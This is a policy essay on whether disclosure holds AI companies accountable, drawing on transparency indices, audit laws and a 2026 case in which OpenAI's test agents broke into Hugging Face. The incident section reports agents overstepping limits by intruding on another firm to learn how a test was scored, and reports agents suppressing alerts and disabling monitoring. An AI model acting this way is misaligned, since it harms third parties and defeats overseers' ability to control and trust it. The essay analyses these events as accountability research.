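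Defenders of disclosure have a good reply, that companies give vague answers when they are asked vague questions. Bommasani and colleagues, who run the Transparency Index, say the index gives companies concrete targets, and the notes to each indicator do rule out most boilerplate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also by Bommasani and colleagues, likewise calls for policymakers to set clear standards for what industry publishes.

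The British data offer some support. Of the reports that named the company's AI supplier, 64.5% were rated substantive on that subject. Jaworski and Sutton treat this figure with caution because naming a supplier already meets part of the test for substance. But that is a reason to use well-designed indicators. A company asked for a name can give it or refuse but can't easily answer with a platitude, so it is obvious which companies refused.

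### Understanding what companies publish

Publishing specific facts doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the company. *Seeing without knowing*, a 2018 article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, sets out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. They object to the assumption that someone who can see inside a system will know how it works and can therefore govern it.

A decision at an AI company may depend on its engineers, a model's behaviour, a contract with a cloud supplier and a deadline. An organisation chart describes the engineers and a benchmark score describes the model's behaviour, but neither describes how all four interact. Ananny and Crawford therefore want people to examine the whole system of humans and machines, not just the inside of one part. They also warn that systems change after someone has documented them, and that an organisation can hide an important fact by releasing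 many unimportant ones.

Too much information can overwhelm readers even when nobody intends it to. Shen and colleagues give the example of federal home loans in the United States, where borrowers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which haven't curbed predatory lending. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors who examined compulsory disclosure across many fields, concluded that most people neither understand the information nor find it useful. The average chatbot user would probably find a full account of how a company collected and processed its training data no easier to understand and no more useful.

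But the average user doesn't have to read the disclosures. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain the facts to everyone else. This is a strong reply, and AI has made it stronger because companies can no longer rely on a report's length to hide an awkward sentence. Jaworski and Sutton used one of Google's cheaper models to extract 24,189 passages about AI from 9,821 annual reports, and published the data for others to use.

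Intermediaries can't recover what a company left out, so this reply answers the problem of overload better than it answers Ananny and Crawford's criticism. Intermediaries also need funding. The UK's AI Security Institute sponsored Jaworski and Sutton's work, but few other bodies would have an obvious reason to sponsor work like it.

### Power to act on the information

Ananny and Crawford also observe that transparency can be disconnected from power. If critics can see what a company does but can't make it respond, they may only become more cynical. Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem for customers, who can punish a company for how it gathered its training data only by switching to a competitor that behaves better. If every good model depends on the same practice, customers have no good alternative.

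Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that screen job candidates with automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools each year for bias by race and gender. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants. The results are specific and easy to compare because the auditor calculates how often the tool selects each group relative to the group it selects most often.

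*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, examined how employers had responded to the law. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Both figures are under 5%, but this doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and the law applies only where the tool plays a large part in the decision, which employers largely judge for themselves. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, and a common rule of thumb treats only lower ratios as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't cover them.

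The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department responsible had received two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. Most of the auditors' test calls about the law to the city's helpline never reached the department.

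The shortage of complaints was predictable. An applicant who has received no notice doesn't know that software rejected her, so she has no reason to complain that the notice was missing. Enforcement that depends on complaints therefore works badly for a disclosure law.

Food labels have the same weakness, although advocates often cite them as the model for AI disclosure. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped randomly sampling products to check their labels, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues conclude that AI disclosure laws need a designated agency with enough money to act, and penalties in proportion to the violation. Agencies that check food at least employ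 scientists who understand it, whereas few governments have many experts on AI.

Information may still be useful to a body that can act. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues for disclosing how automated systems reach decisions, and a main reason it gives is that the people affected can then challenge mistakes. This works best against a government, which often already owes people an explanation and a hearing. For example, someone who loses a benefit can cite the disclosed rule in an appeal. There is no such appeal process for people worried about how fast OpenAI trains its next model.

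Bommasani and colleagues expect the Transparency Index to help others apply pressure, but they don't claim that it fills this gap. They ask policymakers to intervene where companies haven't become more open. The California report goes further by recommending a system for reporting harmful incidents after a model's release. It argues that regulators could deal with many of the problems this uncovers under their existing powers, and that the incident reports would also show where they need new ones. On this view, regulators often lack evidence rather than authority. California's attorney general has since tested that view.

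### Changing conduct as well as reporting

A company can also respond to pressure by improving only its reports. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute called this "transparency-washing" in a 2021 article on the transparency initiatives of IBM, Google and Facebook. She argues that such initiatives draw attention to small procedural questions and away from the companies' power and how they use it. This can happen even when companies report honestly. For example, IBM could answer every question on the Transparency Index truthfully while legislators spent a year debating the questions instead of IBM's conduct.

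Zalnieriute's charge is hard to test because it depends on what legislators would otherwise have done. Legislators in California and New York kept the disclosure duties in their AI laws and dropped the audits, which fits her account. Illinois acted later and included audits, which suggests that disclosure rules can also lead to stronger ones.

Companies can also respond to a disclosure rule in ways that defeat its purpose. After American law began to require labels to declare sesame as an allergen, some food makers added sesame to products that hadn't contained it, because declaring it was safer for them than guaranteeing its absence. The labels were accurate, but people with the allergy had fewer products they could eat. Shen and colleagues expect AI companies to get around disclosure rules in similar ways, for instance by relabelling sensitive data instead of using less of it.

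For years the best evidence that disclosure changes conduct came from restaurants in Los Angeles. In January 1998 the county began giving each restaurant a letter grade, based on its hygiene inspection, to display in its window. Few disclosures are easier to understand or act on, since a customer who sees a C can walk to the next restaurant.

In an influential 2003 study of the restaurant hygiene grades, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. They found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain the whole improvement, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the restaurants had become cleaner.

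In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the illness figures with more hospital data and records of diseases that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before Los Angeles County introduced the grades, so illness would have fallen there whatever the county did. The researchers ran the same analysis on other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, and found the same "effect". The 20% fall therefore reflects the outbreak and isn't evidence that the grades reduced illness.

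The re-analysis doesn't affect the finding that inspection scores rose, but that is weaker evidence, because an inspector who knows that one more point will put an A in the window may be tempted to give it. Even in this unusually favourable case, nobody has shown that disclosure made people healthier. Shen's paper, which Ho co-wrote, cites his earlier work on restaurants for the warning that enforcing disclosure can take staff away from more serious problems.

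The face-recognition audits are a better example for the defenders, because the companies changed the criticised products and not only their descriptions of them. But outsiders had measured the fault directly, and the companies hadn't disclosed it. The case therefore suggests that independent measurement can change conduct, but it is weaker evidence that self-reported indicators can.

Studies of what companies publish about their AI risks usually can't show whether disclosure leads to accountability. *Unmitigated?* (2026) surveyed disclosures by the world's largest companies but didn't directly assess their internal practices. It gave 178 companies the chance to correct the public record and recommends interviews, incident reports and enforcement records as further evidence. It also cites early research on corporate AI ethics principles, which found that publishing them did not indicate that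 practices had changed.

All such studies would miss cases where disclosure works by deterrence. A manager who knows a figure will be public may fix the problem before anyone has to report it, and the company will then publish an unremarkable figure. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* counts this deterrence among the benefits of disclosure. The effect is probably real, at least where managers expect someone to read the figure and challenge the company over it.

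### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The case is useful because the response went well beyond self-reporting. Outsiders investigated, states demanded answers and one sued, so each of the four premises was more likely than usual to hold.

OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of the agents only after the victim, Hugging Face, told it about the attack, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced the incident and promised a technical report. It could hardly have kept the incident secret, since Hugging Face already knew.

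The report came out on 26 August and was substantial. Fortune (2026) describes a 37-page account, released on the same day as a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Few of the British annual reports are nearly as candid.

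A company can describe one incident in detail and still leave out others. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI, according to the state, acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of them, about a third, to the public. OpenAI would still have earned the point on an indicator for whether a company discloses such incidents. An indicator that required the total number might have exposed the difference, but only if someone could check the figure.

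OpenAI's account was also too complex for most people to assess, so METR's role as an intermediary mattered. Three people, one of them from Redwood, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

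The companies' first statements hadn't made the purpose of the intrusion clear. Hugging Face had described it as an attempt to get the answers to a test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This matters for preventing a repeat, because locking up the answers wouldn't have removed the reason for the intrusion.

OpenAI, however, set the scope of the inquiry. METR had seven questions to answer and focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR says the text notes any redaction important to its conclusions. When METR complained of gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more.

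METR could therefore explain what the agents did far better than it could explain why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it. It has since called for independent investigations that find the causes of such behaviour and judge whether a developer's fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any reviewer who can't compel developers to answer has to consider the same risk.

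State officials had that power, or at least more of it. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told Sam Altman to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company, calling the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

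Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than the state's AI acts. This is the use of existing powers that the California report described. OpenAI's publications also helped make the case possible, because the complaint contrasts the company's public assurances of strict control and constant oversight with what happened. It is harder to accuse a company of deception if it has made no such assurances.

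The same fact gives companies a reason to publish less. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's lawyers may well advise it to word the next admission more vaguely, or to make it only when the law requires. That would be a real loss, but barring lawsuits over anything companies have admitted would be worse, because they could then avoid being sued over a problem by admitting it, without having to fix it.

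The subpoena didn't guarantee full answers either. In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and no court has yet ruled on the dispute.

The civil penalties could be trivial. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, roughly the value of the free computing credits that METR used in its investigation. A court could reach a much larger total by counting each misled customer, for example. Bonta is also asking for two things that would hurt more, an order making OpenAI change its practices and any profits that came from breaking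 the law.

OpenAI had already changed some of its conduct by then, not just its reports. It paused parts of its AI training for two weeks, and on 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, Fortune (2026) reported. It also announced stricter isolation and more monitoring, which it expected to add 20% to the computing needed for some aspects of training.

It is much less clear that disclosure caused the change. The pause and the new safeguards came before METR's report, the subpoena and the lawsuit. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives a second reason for the changes, which is that OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. An attack by its own agents would probably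 have alarmed the company's engineers even if nobody outside had heard of it. Still, the public announcement and the letter from 15 states came before the pause and the safeguards, and they gave OpenAI good reason to show that it was acting.

The announcement had a clearer effect on other companies. Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their own AI systems had misbehaved in similar ways, and ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* attributes these admissions to the OpenAI case. A private settlement between OpenAI and Hugging Face could not have had this effect.

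OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities in its models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July and has described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible listing. Outsiders will be able to compare the new framework with the old one, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish the evidence they would need to learn whether the people who now apply the framework can stop a training run.

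## Disclosure compared with remedies that limit power

Suppose a developer called Cedar answers every question that researchers and legislators have thought of, and auditors confirm the answers. Cedar is also the only company whose model can run one country's tax, benefits and hospital systems, and the government pays it $2 billion a year to do so. Cedar then openly announces that it will charge $4 billion a year from January and will no longer admit inspectors.

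Because of the disclosure, voters know what the contract costs and how dependent their government has become, and a legislator who wants to fund an alternative has the figures to argue for one. But in January the government will still pay the $4 billion and lose its inspectors, because it has no other supplier.

If the government could also hire a competitor for $2.5 billion a year, plus $300 million to switch, it would save money on a one-year contract by leaving Cedar once Cedar asked for more than $2.8 billion. The competitor would give the government bargaining power that Cedar's reports could not, so it could also refuse to sign without inspectors.

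### Giving customers somewhere else to go

Antitrust law is the most familiar way to create or protect competitors. The Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* calls for authorities in the United States, the EU and Britain to block mergers and partnerships that threaten competition in AI, and to break up monopolies where necessary. It also calls for foundation models to be interoperable, which would make it easier for customers to switch. The Institute wants cloud computing regulated as a public utility, so that a cloud company couldn't give its own AI business better access to chips than it gives a competitor.

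Antitrust cases are slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and won in August 2024. A year later the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. A successful case could also lead to more racing by increasing the number of AI developers. Forethought wants power over AI spread widely but grants that a single project could reduce racing, invest more in safety and protect its models better from theft.

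A government can act sooner as a customer. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A secret loyalty or security flaw in one supplier's model would then affect only part of an army, and models from different developers could monitor one another. The government would have to pay for more than one system and make them work together. It would also have to check which developer's model each contractor uses, because two contractors may be reselling the same one.

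Having several suppliers doesn't restrain the government. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that developers often can't police how governments use their models, because many contracts forbid them to keep the data. It proposes limits on how much autonomous force one person can command, and comprehensive logs of government AI use that oversight bodies could examine. Such rules might slow adoption, and Forethought takes this risk seriously because a democracy also has to keep up with foreign competitors.

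Governments could also own computing capacity. California's SB 53 provides for a consortium to design a public cluster called CalCompute. Universities and small companies could use a cluster like this to train models or test other people's without renting from a large cloud company. Matching a frontier developer's computing capacity would cost far more. A state that spent $1 billion would be spending roughly a seventieth of what Anthropic has committed for the year after its listing. Public ownership also gives more power to whoever runs the government, so the rules for allocating the machines would matter as much as their number.

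### Controlling what developers do with their models

Sharing access to the most capable models would reduce the advantage of the people who build them. Forethought would set different terms for different abilities. It would make models that are good at strategy widely available. Hacking abilities would go first to people who secure critical systems, and the ability to automate AI research would go to a developer's employees and auditors so that they could detect secret loyalties. Military abilities would not be widely released, and several government bodies would oversee them.

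The main drawback of sharing access more widely is that each new user might misuse the model or let someone steal it. Forethought still considers access by only one actor the worst arrangement. Sharing with only one favoured party can have a similar effect. Under a recent executive order, parts of the US government get some frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners do.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes. In California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, for example, the Attorney General argues that internet users shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to test more carefully. But courts usually act after the damage is done, and an executive who had used AI to seize a country would have little to fear from a lawsuit.

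Courts also need evidence in the defendant's possession. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

Licensing would let a government intervene before harm occurs. Forethought suggests that regulation could require developers to get approval for certain dangerous projects or deployments. Senators and witnesses raised licensing at a US Senate hearing in May 2023, where Altman testified. A regulator with this power could have stopped Cedar from releasing a model until it admitted inspectors. But delay costs money, and a start-up can't wait for a decision as long as Google can. A government could also abuse the power by refusing licences to developers that wouldn't do it favours.

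### Whether the rules protect large companies

Critics make a similar objection to disclosure. *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* (Meehan, 2023) warns that large companies often benefit from new regulations because smaller competitors can't afford to comply. Large companies can also hire lobbyists to shape the rules. On this view, Altman had good commercial reasons to welcome regulation at the hearing.

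The arithmetic supports the first part of this objection. If reporting cost $5 million a year, it would take 25% of revenue at a company with $20 million in annual revenue and 0.01% at one with $50 billion.

California, New York and Illinois have largely answered it by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. At that threshold, the same $5 million would be 1% of revenue, a burden but one unlikely to ruin a developer. In California, smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state's training-data law has no revenue threshold, but the vague summaries companies have posted can't have cost them much.

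Revenue is a poor measure of power, so a revenue threshold can exempt powerful companies. A well-funded developer that kept its best model for internal use might sell almost nothing and be exempt from most of the rules. A threshold that also counted spending on compute would cover it.

Thresholds don't address lobbying. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' assessment, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom after the Hugging Face attack to ask for stronger rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The request may be sincere and the rules may be good, but legislators still have reason to ask smaller developers and outside researchers how such rules should work, instead of relying on the company that proposed them.

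### California's agreement with OpenAI

Power can also be divided within a company. Forethought recommends strong independent boards, separate teams for different stages of development, and a rule that several people must approve any use of a model without its normal restrictions. A developer can take a digital fingerprint of a finished model and use it to check later whether anyone has tampered with the model. These precautions slow down the work, and a chief executive who introduced them can often remove them. They are harder to remove if someone outside the company can enforce them.

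California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained enforceable conditions of this kind from OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed that a new for-profit corporation run the business while the nonprofit concentrated on charity. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions".

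Bonta had leverage because his office supervises charities with assets in California. After negotiations with him and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, OpenAI kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new corporation. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, which include these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
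- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of the corporation's mission, and pay for experts to help him review it.
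- The corporation must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

Only the last two terms are mainly about information. The others determine who can make decisions and on what grounds, and California's courts can settle disputes about them. But the agreement gives Bonta only notice of a change of control, with no express veto, so he might have to sue to stop one. The Foundation also keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can choose to give up.

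The safety committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has monitored the restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. His testimony is better evidence of a working check than a published policy would be. But the public heard it only because Elon Musk had sued Altman, and outsiders don't know when the delays happened or why.

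They also don't know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. The committee's power to halt a release would have been of little use, since the agents were still in testing. The agreement also gives the committee an approval right over actions relating to safety and security. This right might cover tests, but OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets that phrase. Bonta has since sued the Foundation as well as the corporation.

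The campaigners' report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board, so most of them oversee themselves. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who, like Kolter, would sit only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The campaigners also cite court filings on Altman's personal stakes, worth more than $2 billion, in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

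At least one of their criticisms goes further than the agreement's text. They write that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly. It actually requires the corporation to supply whatever the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board settle any disagreement between the two. The committee should therefore be able to get staff if the board wants it to. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any dedicated staff to support its oversight.

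OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the shared directors as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), writes that no company in the industry has stronger mission-focused governance. That claim is reasonable on paper, since the Foundation appoints every director, while Anthropic's trust elects four of seven. Directors who know the business well may also be harder to mislead.

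But people struggle to hold themselves to account, and the Foundation has a financial reason to favour growth. It started with 26% of the corporation and will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. It still judges the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, under which the nonprofit would have had no control.

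The required annual report could help settle some of these disputes. The agreement specifies only that the report must cover progress towards the mission, so Not For Private Gain has proposed eight topics. They include how often the safety committee has used its powers, what money and staff it has, and whether its powers would survive a stock market listing. These are in effect indicators for one company's structure, and would be more useful than another general account of the company's values. Christiano seems likely to agree, since in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) he asks the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

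### Whether disclosure has to come first

In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, urged Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial. He can't terminate the deal without OpenAI's consent, but his agreement not to object to the restructuring depends on OpenAI having left no material facts out of its disclosures to him.

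People who want disclosure first can make the same point about the other remedies, all of which require facts that outsiders often lack.

| Remedy | Facts needed to apply it | Who can get them now |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action | Market shares, stakes in competitors, terms of cloud contracts | Competition authorities, through legal demands |
| Several suppliers | Which model each product uses, how long a switch would take | Governments, through their own contracts |
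| Public compute | What training and testing cost, who needs machine time | Governments, in part |
| Shared access | What internal models can do, who already uses them | Mostly the developers |
| Liability | Incidents, earlier warnings, how managers responded | Courts and attorneys general |
| Licensing | Planned training compute, results of tests for dangerous abilities | The EU's AI Office, in part |
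| Divided authority | Who can stop a training run or release, who sits on which board | Company boards, and for OpenAI the attorney general |

Disclosure laws are also easier to pass. Meehan observes that few policies are as likely to win support from both left and right. A modest disclosure law may do more good than a licensing system that never passes, and the facts disclosed may persuade people to support stronger measures.

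The same political appeal worries critics, because a government that has passed a disclosure law can leave the public and the market to punish bad conduct. Legislators as well as companies can then take credit for openness, which is transparency washing on a larger scale. Delay also favours the companies, because finding a second supplier would be much easier before Cedar's model ran the hospitals than after. Forethought similarly argues that safeguards against coups must be in place before AI can help with one.

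In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European Code. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the voluntary one. For example, OpenAI commits in the voluntary document to working with outside evaluators, but in the new one it says only that it "may" seek their input. OpenAI can face penalties for breaking the weaker commitment, but SB 53 does not penalize it for abandoning the stronger one.

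The case for waiting is strongest for licensing and shared access, because officials still know too little about internal models to decide which ones should need approval or who should have access to them. It is much weaker where an authority can demand the facts itself. Bonta didn't need a public index to negotiate with OpenAI, and he secured the annual reports as part of the deal. According to the report card, the Federal Trade Commission used its legal powers in October 2026 to demand that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on safety incidents.

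Legislators can also put disclosure and a stronger measure in the same law, as Illinois did. Its audits begin a year after its disclosure rules, so the state will have some disclosures to learn from first. But the audits will begin unless the state changes the law, so companies that want to avoid them will have to persuade it to do so.
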